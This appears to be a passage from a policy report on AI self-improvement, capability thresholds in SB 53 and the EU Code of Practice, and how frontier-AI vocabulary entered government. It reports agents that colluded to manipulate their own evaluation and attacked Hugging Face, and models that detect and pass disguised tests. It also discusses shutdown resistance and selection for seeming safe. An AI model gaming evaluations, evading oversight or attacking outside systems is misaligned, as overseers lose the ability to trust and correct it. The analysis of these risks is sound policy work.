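The letter also described an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in. The incident was a loss of control under the European definition but not under the International AI Safety Report's, because the agents did not stay outside OpenAI's control. It did not involve self-improvement, but a company that relies on thousands of agents for its research could expect more incidents like it.

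### The primer and the reasons progress might slow

On the same day as Burnham's appearance, the AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer* for a wider audience. It separates two ideas that the prime minister's statement treats as one. "AI R&D automation" is the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, which already write code, run experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas. The institute uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the full automation of that process. In late 2026 people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

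The institute gave two reasons for concern about automation short of that endpoint. First, faster research would bring forward the abilities needed for cyberattacks and biological misuse, and could outpace the work of measuring those abilities and developing safeguards. This concern can be stated entirely in the vocabulary of 2023, with self-improvement treated as something that brings misuse sooner. Second, as AI systems do more of the work, each generation shapes the next more, which raises the old worry that a system's goals may not carry over to its successor.

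The primer says the pace and extent of automation are uncertain, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider two possible constraints. Finding better algorithms may require ever more computing power for experiments, and every new model takes time to train, however clever its designers are. Cost could also slow progress, though not for a program that could improve itself by editing a few files. The British discussion paper put the development cost of the most capable models of 2023 at tens of millions of pounds, and projected that it would reach hundreds of millions or even billions.

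Discoveries may also get harder as the easy ones run out. Eth and Davidson express this as the return to software research, *r*, the number of times that AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that better software means proportionately more research. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

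| Return to research (*r*) | Each doubling compared with the last | If the first takes 12 months, the next three take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 24, 48 and 96 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 2 | About 0.71 times as long | 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |

Full automation therefore does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down despite the feedback. If *r* is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster until something outside the model, such as the supply of chips or the time needed for training, limits progress.

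People who have looked at similar evidence disagree about which case applies. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real and expects rapid progress, but argues that it will not lead to a sudden takeoff. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also sceptical.

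One doubling of pace over about a year is not enough to decide between them. It happened while people still directed most of the work and companies were adding chips, so it is weak evidence about *r* in a fully automated laboratory. Experts at a workshop in July 2025 also could not agree how far the automation would go. CSET's report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, traces the disagreement to their underlying assumptions and discusses what new evidence could help resolve it. METR's study is some of that evidence, and it supports those who expected a real effect early, but not yet those who expect an explosion.

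### An old prediction or a different process

The return of the phrase could look like a vindication of the people who used it in 2016 and 2017, and they were right about the general direction. They had said that AI would come to do AI research, that this could speed up, and that confinement and monitoring would be among the problems. Official forecasts of the time, which put all of this decades away, look poor. Ten years later, an AI system led about a quarter of one leading company's research and development, and a government institute warned that oversight might not keep up.

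They were less right about the mechanism. Lambert quotes a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky in which recursion begins when someone gives an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". The post imagines a single program working on itself, and the American plan of 2016 likewise had software modifying software. In 2026 the institute described a company with staff, budgets and data centres, which passes one task after another to AI systems that help to build a different system, the next model. This looks less like a program rewriting itself than like the gradual hand-over in the British discussion paper, in which competition gives everyone a reason to delegate more. Good's 1965 version fits better, because in it a machine designs another machine.

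The difference would matter to anyone who tried to apply the 2017 wording as a rule. Principle 22 depends on what a system's makers designed it to do. A developer could answer that it designed its model to write software and run experiments, for customers as well as its own staff, and that none of its models improves itself. The feedback occurs when the company's staff use the model to help build better ones, so a rule about the design of a single system would probably miss it.

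Step-by-step automation also makes it hard to say when the danger begins. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. A rise from under 1% to 26% between February and the autumn is a gradual change, not the single moment that Burnham's "tipping point" suggests. A company might automate all its research and keep control because it could still inspect the results and stop the machines, while another might lose control even with a person in every meeting, if that person no longer understood what was happening.

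Gradual self-improvement gives at least some warning, as Obama had hoped in 2016. But in November 2026, much of what the British government knew about automated research came from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to release, and from an evaluator that Anthropic had agreed to let in.

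## From existential risk to capability thresholds

Burnham's warning was vague about how severe the danger was. Two European leaders had been more explicit in the autumn of 2023, when both spoke publicly of human extinction. The declaration their governments adopted at Bletchley that November did not mention extinction. Severity is still the reason for the laws and company policies that followed, but when anyone has to act under them depends mostly on what a model can do in a test.

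### Extinction in speeches, catastrophe in the declaration

Both leaders quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction that AI experts and company heads had signed in May. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that organised it, wrote in a preamble that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the center hoped a short statement would open up discussion.

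The statement contains only one of the four parts of a risk text, severity. It refers to AI in general, describes no route to extinction and assigns no duties. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, institutions and global action but proposed no specific rule. A politician could therefore quote the statement without accepting any particular measure.

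In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the sentence to the European Parliament. She then asked legislators to finish the AI Act, proposed an international scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change, and offered start-ups the use of European supercomputers to train their models. None of these measures was specific to extinction, and the last would help more companies build advanced AI.

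Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the same sentence on 26 October and said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of AI sometimes called "super intelligence". He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this now and that some experts thought it would never happen. He declined to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead he used the possibility of extinction to argue for finding out what models could do, and announced an institute to test new ones so that companies would not be "marking their own homework".

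The summit opened six days later. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence". Governments could sign this wording whether they feared extinction or considered the idea unrealistic.

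The declaration attributes the potential harm to the models' "most significant capabilities", and its requests to developers also concern capabilities. The governments encouraged companies to test their systems and to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". They also promised to work on evaluation metrics and testing tools themselves. Only one sentence addresses how severe the harm could be, and the practical passages don't depend on it.

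Part of the contrast arises because Sunak could choose the words of his speeches, while the declaration needed the consent of every government that signed it. Both proposed testing, although the governments at Bletchley left out the risk of extinction that Sunak had spoken of.

### A legal minimum for catastrophe

"Catastrophic" doesn't specify an amount of harm, so a legislature that wants to bind a company has to define it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023), a paper by 21 researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits, gave an early definition. It covered "extreme" risks, such as harm that kills tens of thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also included political disruption on a similar scale, such as a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of governments and the public.

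California's legislators chose a much lower minimum for SB 53. In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

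- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or in the same way does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version that set the minimum at more than 100 people. The final number probably came more from bargaining than from any theory of what makes a harm catastrophic.

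A harm has to meet both the numerical test and one of the descriptions in the list. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* is easy to misread because it lists the death toll and the three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough. Under the statute, a model that evaded its developer's control would not pose a catastrophic risk unless it could foreseeably contribute to harm on the required scale. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form. Biology researchers consider a similar question when they compare a chatbot with the internet.

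The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up gradually. If a model committed a thousand unrelated thefts of $1 million each, the total would reach $1 billion, but no single theft would come near the minimum.

SB 53 covers extinction only because extinction would exceed its threshold of 50 deaths. An event that killed all eight billion people would be about 160 million times as deadly as one at that threshold, yet both fall into the same legal category and carry the same duties. The Legislature wrote in a statement of intent that it hoped developers would take care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks, but it did not make their legal duties increase with that scale.

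The European Union's Code of Practice sets no minimum death toll for systemic risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The reference to the market comes from the AI Act, which legally regulates products sold in the EU. Companies that sign the code must always assess four "specified" systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation, which has no counterpart in SB 53, means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

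The code comes closest to the idea of existential risk in its list of six characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. One is that the harm would be "difficult or impossible to reverse", which is similar to the permanent loss in Bostrom's definition. However, a risk can be systemic without this characteristic.

| Text | How severe the harm must be |
|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Extinction |
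| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | For example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic", with no number |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Significant impact on the EU market, with no number |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |

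The Californian approach has spread. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, compares the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and says they treat catastrophe as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The law now also names loss of control as a route to harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, list SB 53, the EU code and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal as including obligations on loss of control.

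### What sets off the duties in California

The minimum of 50 deaths determines which risks a company has to think about. It does not determine when the company has to do something, for which SB 53 relies on other facts:

| Duty | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Training a frontier model and having annual revenue above $500 million |
| Publish a report on a model | Releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model |
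| Apply safeguards | Whatever the company's own framework specifies |
| Report a serious incident within 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| Report an incident within 24 hours | An imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule that the company proposes |

The duty to apply safeguards is the one that could prevent a disaster, but the state does not define when it applies. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it applies safeguards when its assessments show they are needed. The company must then follow what it has published. The severity of the harm, the whole content of the May 2023 statement, has become a background condition, and the duty to apply safeguards now depends on a level of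 capability that the company chooses.

### Two rules for deciding when to act

Asilomar principle 21 calls for effort in proportion to expected impact, which is the sum of each possible harm's probability times its size. A capability threshold instead requires precautions only if a model's test result passes a set line.

A hypothetical case shows how much the two rules can differ. Suppose that over the next year, a company's new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping human control and causing extinction, and a 1 in 2 chance of being used in an attack that kills 1,000 people. The company tests the model for the abilities that each danger would require, and its policy requires safeguards for any score of 50% or more.

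| | Loss of control | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (invented) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Deaths if it happens | 8 billion | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 80,000 | 500 |
| Test score (invented) | 20% | 62% |
| Share of effort under principle 21 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Result under the capability threshold | No safeguards required | Safeguards required |

Principle 21 calls for 160 times as much effort on the unlikely danger as on the likely one, whereas the threshold requires action only on the likely one. SB 53 does not resolve this difference because, although both dangers would kill more than 50 people, the statute does not specify whether a 1 in 100,000 chance is "material".

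The answer under principle 21 depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction. If the true figure were 1 in 100 million, the expected deaths from loss of control would fall from 80,000 to 80, and the likely attack would deserve about 86% of the effort. The two dangers would deserve equal effort at 1 in 16 million. Officials cannot determine by experiment which probability is right. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but "plausibly" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

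Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make this objection in a critical review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They argue that expected impact is particularly hard to estimate for existential risks, because claims about them are speculative and nobody can prove or disprove them. They would rather regulators look at how companies and institutions use AI now. Their objection is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the probability of extinction, but it does not show that the probability is low. An official who ignores the risk is also relying on an estimate close to zero.

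A threshold avoids the dispute because people whose estimates of extinction risk differ a thousandfold can still agree that a model scored 62%. Shevlane and colleagues removed probability even more directly by proposing to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". Under this rule of thumb, an evaluator does not have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack or how likely the model is to pursue a harmful goal.

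The drawback is that a threshold does not reflect the difference between a thousand deaths and eight billion unless the people who set it considered that difference. A careful company could require safeguards against loss of control at a score of 15% because the potential harm is so great, and accept a higher score where the worst outcome is limited. It would then be using expected impact to set the thresholds and test results to decide what happens to each model. The two rules are compatible if companies work this way, but readers cannot tell from a published score of 50% whether they did.

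Some proposals would make that reasoning explicit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends sorting AI systems into tiers by the risk they pose, estimated numerically where possible, rather than only by whether a harmful capability exists. Where the margin of error would be too large, it recommends working through scenarios systematically and making the level of risk clear. This probably means estimating the risk of attacks numerically when they resemble past ones, and describing the risk of extinction in words.

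The EU code combines the two approaches. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and one suggested format is a probability range in percent multiplied by a range of damage in euros. But they must define their risk tiers, which serve as thresholds, "in terms of model capabilities", and may add risk estimates to those definitions.

### From a threat to a safeguard

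The procedure that leads from a feared event to a precaution is much the same in the paper by Shevlane and colleagues and in the EU code. For a biological attack by someone without expert training, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer describes how the harm could happen, including who would attempt it and where a model might help. This description is a threat model. The code uses the term "systemic risk scenario" for much the same thing.
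2. The developer works out which ability the scenario depends on. In this case it might be guiding a beginner through difficult laboratory work and correcting mistakes.
3. Evaluators test for that ability. Under the code, they must try at least as hard to bring it out as the relevant attackers could, and they should have access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The code considers 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.
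4. The developer compares the result with its threshold, leaving a safety margin for errors in the test and for later improvements to the model.
5. If the model is over the line, the developer adds safeguards. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and receive, limit access to approved customers or protect the weights better against theft.
6. The developer checks whether the safeguards work and decides whether to go ahead. A signatory of the code may proceed only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, delay or withdraw the model and assess it again.

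CSET describes the European procedure as a cycle that providers repeat until every risk they have identified is acceptable. Monitoring continues after release, because users may find applications that no tester thought of.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted the procedure to begin before training. A developer would test smaller models for early signs of trouble, try to predict how a larger one would behave, and evaluate the larger model at regular intervals during training. A worrying result could justify delaying or pausing the training run. The White House's 2016 rule had called for checks only before deployment.

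"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities. Some, such as cyberattacks and acquiring weapons, are mainly useful to a malicious person. Others, such as the ability to tell whether it is being tested, would help an AI system pursue a harmful goal of its own. The list also includes "AI development", the ability to build new AI systems or to make people who build them much more productive.

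The risk of losing control of a model depends on what it tends to do as well as what it is able to do, so Shevlane and colleagues proposed a second kind of test, the alignment evaluation, which looks for behaviour such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They expected this kind to be the most difficult to develop. For example, a model's answer in a test that it does not object to being switched off would be little evidence of how it would behave with a real chance to prevent it.

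Most of this became an international promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, early in 2025. According to the UK Government, the companies would explain in these frameworks when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and how they would keep risks below that threshold. In the most extreme circumstances, if safeguards could not do this, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

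This promise went further than the 2023 White House commitments, which did not require companies to withhold a model that did badly in testing. It covers development as well as release, so in principle it could require a company to stop a training run, which none of the governments at Bletchley had asked for. But it is voluntary, and the companies decide what counts as intolerable, with advice from governments "as appropriate". The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* describes a parallel agreement by 27 nations to develop shared risk thresholds. When California legislated sixteen months later, it still left the thresholds to the companies.

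### The lines that companies have drawn

Anthropic had published a policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before either summit. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI says policies like this one provided a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

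The biological thresholds of 2025 were defined by how much a model could help a particular kind of person. Anthropic set one at significantly helping someone with a basic technical education to make a CBRN weapon. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not confirmed that the model crossed this threshold, but it could not rule it out, so it applied stricter safeguards. This approach is sensible when tests are uncertain. It also means that the burden of proof matters as much as where the threshold is set, since a company that waited for proof of danger would have released the same model with weaker safeguards.

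Anthropic has since changed its policy several times. According to its history of the policy, it released a substantially different third version in February 2026 and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Novel weapons are a greater concern than known ones because existing vaccines, treatments and detectors may not work against them. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the whole policy as Anthropic's "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

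Recursive self-improvement also entered the newer vocabulary through company thresholds. Anthropic's policy in 2025 included a threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 made self-improvement its own category, separate from cybersecurity and from biology and chemistry. The highest threshold in that category was fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

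Unlike Asilomar principle 22, a threshold based on the speed of research applies whatever the developer designed its model to do. But it allows a great deal of acceleration before it triggers any action. From the doubled pace METR estimated for late 2026, progress would still have to speed up by a factor of about 2.5 to reach a fivefold threshold, and the people in charge might already find it hard to keep up.

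The EU code gives companies less freedom to leave this subject out. It names self-improvement as a possible source of loss of control. Because loss of control is one of the code's four specified risks, signatories must define measurable tiers for it. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the signatory must estimate when it expects the model to reach that tier.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) uses the code's list of risks to compare several companies' frameworks, including xAI's from August 2025. METR (2025) published a sample framework that companies without a policy can use as a template. It covers the four specified risks and matches safeguards to tiers of capability.

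### How thresholds can fail

A company that sets its own capability thresholds can also change them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Frequent revision is not a sign of bad faith, since people learned a great deal about AI in those years and an outdated threshold is of little use. But commercial pressure to revise a threshold is strongest when a valuable model is close to reaching it, and outsiders may find it difficult to tell a revision made under that pressure from an honest correction.

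SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company follows its framework. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and explain why their criteria keep risk acceptable. These measures make it harder for a company to weaken a threshold quietly, but it can still openly set a lenient one and keep to it.

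Tests can also miss what a model is able to do. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had been in use for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. To address this, the code requires testers to try as hard as a real attacker would, but that means matching techniques that attackers may not have invented yet.

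A model may also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues raised this as a future possibility in 2023. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was detecting most of the AI Security Institute's disguised tests. The code requires companies to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, and Shevlane and colleagues suggested examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Judging by the institute's letter to Burnham, neither measure provides much assurance yet.

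Developers can unintentionally make the problem worse. If test questions end up in the training data, a model may learn to pass the test while remaining dangerous in other situations. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed cars to pollute less during official tests. They recommend keeping some tests private. Even then, a developer that repeatedly discards models that fail and keeps those that pass might gradually select for models that are good at appearing safe.

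Tests can also overstate a model's danger. A model might answer written questions about virology as well as an expert and still give beginners little help in a laboratory, as the 2025 trial with novices suggests. A company that acted on the written test would then restrict a useful product for little benefit. This mistake is easier to correct than a missed danger, because a company can loosen its restrictions later but cannot recall information people have already received.

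The difficulty most relevant to self-improvement is a sudden jump in ability between one test and the next. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on small ones may give no warning. Even steady progress can cross a line unnoticed if tests are too far apart. If some measured ability doubles every *d* months and *t* months pass between tests, then

**growth between tests = 2^(t/d)**

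Suppose that the measured ability doubles every four months and the company tests every six. The ability would grow 2.8 times between tests, so a model at 36% of the threshold in January could be over it by July. If AI-assisted research cut the doubling time to two months, the ability would grow eightfold between tests, and a model at 13% of the threshold could cross it in the same six months. A safety margin that is more than large enough at one rate of progress can therefore be far too small at a faster rate.

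The obvious remedy is more frequent testing, which the code requires in a limited form. Besides the full assessment before a model goes on the market, signatories must run lighter tests at points they set in advance, based on elapsed time, stages of development or the amount of computation used in training. Tests tied to computation would become more frequent if a developer trained faster, but not if better algorithms achieved more with the same computation.

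The timing of the full assessment is also a concern when a company uses AI to do its research. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers might need to evaluate models before giving them to their own engineers as coding assistants. SB 53 adopts part of this idea by requiring large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to the state, by default every three months. In the example with a four-month doubling time, the measured ability would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between summaries, or 2.8 with a two-month doubling time.

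## Why governments accepted the frontier vocabulary

Few politicians used the term "frontier model" at the start of 2023, but by September 2025 it was in a California law. There are four plausible reasons for this. People worried about extreme risks may have picked words that officials would find respectable. Companies had released products that officials could test. Security agencies already dealt with the threat of biological and cyber attacks, and did not need to know when AGI would arrive to do so. And the AI industry may have steered the agenda to suit itself.

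These reasons are compatible. The changes of government in Britain in July 2024 and in the United States in January 2025 help show how much each one explains, because the new governments had no loyalty to their predecessors' vocabulary.

### Words for a Washington audience

Some advocates chose their words with officials in mind. Guest (2023), in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, compared six terms that people could use when trying to improve government policy on extreme risks from AI, looking for ones that described the right systems without "unnecessarily negative connotations". Guest expected "superintelligence" to sound weird or like science fiction to many people, and to divide AI ethics researchers because it plainly refers to the future. "Frontier" had a better record in Washington, at least among Democrats. Guest's examples were John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier"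 and the proposed Endless Frontier Act.

The guide is good evidence of motive but poor evidence of what caused the change in vocabulary, because Guest wrote it after the Frontier Model Forum was founded and observed that the industry already seemed to have settled on "frontier". Guest's own default was the plainer "advanced AI". Some reasons for avoiding the older words also concerned accuracy more than tone. "Superintelligence" is too narrow, because a system could be extremely dangerous without being much smarter than people. One policy specialist Guest quoted was wary of "AGI" partly because it suggests a single point at which the risk becomes catastrophic.

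*AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) attributes a similar calculation to politicians. It argues that they were embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them completely, so they adopted the "malleable term" AI safety, which could cover both those fears and more ordinary security risks. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, names no official who reasoned this way. But the term was malleable. *AI Safety Summit*, a UK government paper on the scope of the Bletchley meeting, acknowledged that AI safety had no "universally agreed definition".

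Politicians who used the new words still talked openly about extinction, which suggests that the words were not a euphemism. Sunak and von der Leyen both quoted the statement on extinction in the autumn of 2023. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists "rogue AI" among the four main categories of risk that participants discussed at Bletchley. City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* reports that one participant in a roundtable at that year's Conservative Party conference took the opposite view to Guest's advice, saying that nobody would come to the table unless they heard that it was "about life and death".

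Not everyone found "frontier" more respectable. In a ConservativeHome article, *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, Kuszynski (2023) complained that the government's fixation on frontier AI had "only further legitimised the sci-fi debate". Careful wording therefore explains the texts governments agreed on better than it explains the politics around them. Talk of extinction helped get leaders' attention, and milder words made it easier for 28 countries to sign a declaration.

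### Models that officials could test

In 2023 officials could examine GPT-4 and its rivals, whereas no superintelligent system had ever existed to test. Britain and the United States set up testing institutes late that year. By the end of 2024, as MacCarthy notes, the two institutes had jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies.

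The existence of models to test only partly explains when governments accepted the vocabulary. Outside developers had been using GPT-3 since 2020, but governments showed little interest in testing it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which let millions of people try a language model for themselves, was probably as important as having models to test.

The availability of products to test also cannot explain why governments put pathogens and hacking at the top of their list of risks. Making Science Public quotes Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at the University of Sheffield, who saw no evidence of an existential threat. Sharkey pointed instead to systems already used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance, many of which were inaccurate and biased against people of colour, women and people with disabilities. Officials could have tested those systems too, probably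 more easily than a chatbot's knowledge of virology.

### Work for existing agencies

Biology and cyber already had agencies responsible for them, as the British and American announcements about their testing institutes show. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) lists the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office among its AI institute's partners. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the intelligence agencies among the American institute's partners.

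These agencies could test whether a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen without deciding when AGI would arrive, a question on which experts disagreed widely. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Company leaders expected it soon. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) quotes the head of Anthropic as writing that AI would "almost certainly" be better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2026. A policy based on AGI would have required ministers to choose between these forecasts.

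This independence from forecasts proved useful. In July 2025, the Brookings commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. About a year later, Claude was leading roughly a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. A policy based on the commentary's forecast would have needed rewriting, but the case for testing models in biology and cyber was unaffected.

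People who feared extinction and people who thought that fear absurd could both support such tests. MacCarthy, for example, welcomed the chance to marginalise existential risk "once and for all", but counted cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons made by non-experts among the real and urgent dangers, and wanted the testing institutes to continue.

The best explanation for the choice of risks is that they fit the work of existing agencies. This does not explain the timing, because the agencies had much the same duties in 2016, when there was no capable model for them to examine. The public evidence on biological risk was thin in October 2023, so having an agency ready to do the work seems to have mattered more than strong evidence.

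### Whether industry set the agenda

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, thought the wrong people were leading the debate. Stilgoe (2023), in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, began with the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where biologists agreed guidelines for genetic engineering. The researchers who set the agenda would also have to follow the rules, and Senator Ted Kennedy complained that they were making public policy "in private". Stilgoe thought the 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI was more inclusive but repeated some of the same mistakes, and he called its principles "weak and speculative".

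Stilgoe wanted the people whose lives AI would disrupt to be heard at Sunak's planned summit. Otherwise, he warned, governments risked "governing an imaginary technology rather than a real one". When the agenda came out in October, he concluded that ministers had let the AI industry set it.

The documents offer some support for this. The British government's first definition of frontier AI closely followed the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper OpenAI had published, and the White House commitments did not cover the companies' existing products. Guest noted that using the word "frontier" might make people seem more sympathetic to industry.

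Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, replied to Stilgoe that the first proper definition came from *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others". This is correct, and outsiders also helped to write the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. But a company can still benefit from a paper that outsiders mostly wrote.

Outsiders may also have sponsors with their own aims. According to a 2025 position paper by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. A funder that fears catastrophe may promote some of the same ideas as a company that wants light regulation, but for different reasons.

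The companies said they had founded their forum to minimise the risks of their models. An opinion article, UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023), argued that people should accept the warnings of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as sincere. Hinton had resigned from Google over his fears, which makes a commercial motive unlikely in his case. Altman's motives are harder to judge, because he could believe his warnings and still benefit from them commercially.

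OpenAI's publications suggest that it was not trying to get rid of the older vocabulary. In 2023 it also published "Governance of superintelligence" and announced a project to align superintelligent systems with human aims, both of which Guest lists. Stilgoe's argument applies to both vocabularies, since technologists also led the discussion in 2017. It therefore explains who had the most influence better than why the words changed.

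### What remained after Executive Order 14110

A better test of industry influence is whether governments kept the measures that companies might have preferred to avoid. The main such measure in the United States was the reporting duty in Biden's order, which Trump revoked after less than fifteen months. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces with comments, the Trump administration said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

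The testing institute survived, and its agreements with companies were voluntary. One would expect this result if the companies' wishes had decided the matter, but also if the companies had said nothing, because Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the order and opposed regulation of many other industries.

### Paris

The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Delegations received the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) for adoption. The statement covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration, but does not mention frontier models, biological weapons or catastrophic harm. Its only link to the earlier vocabulary is a short passage that praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the companies' voluntary commitments.

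Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was there, wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority. Companies and researchers presented their work on safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, was discussed in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

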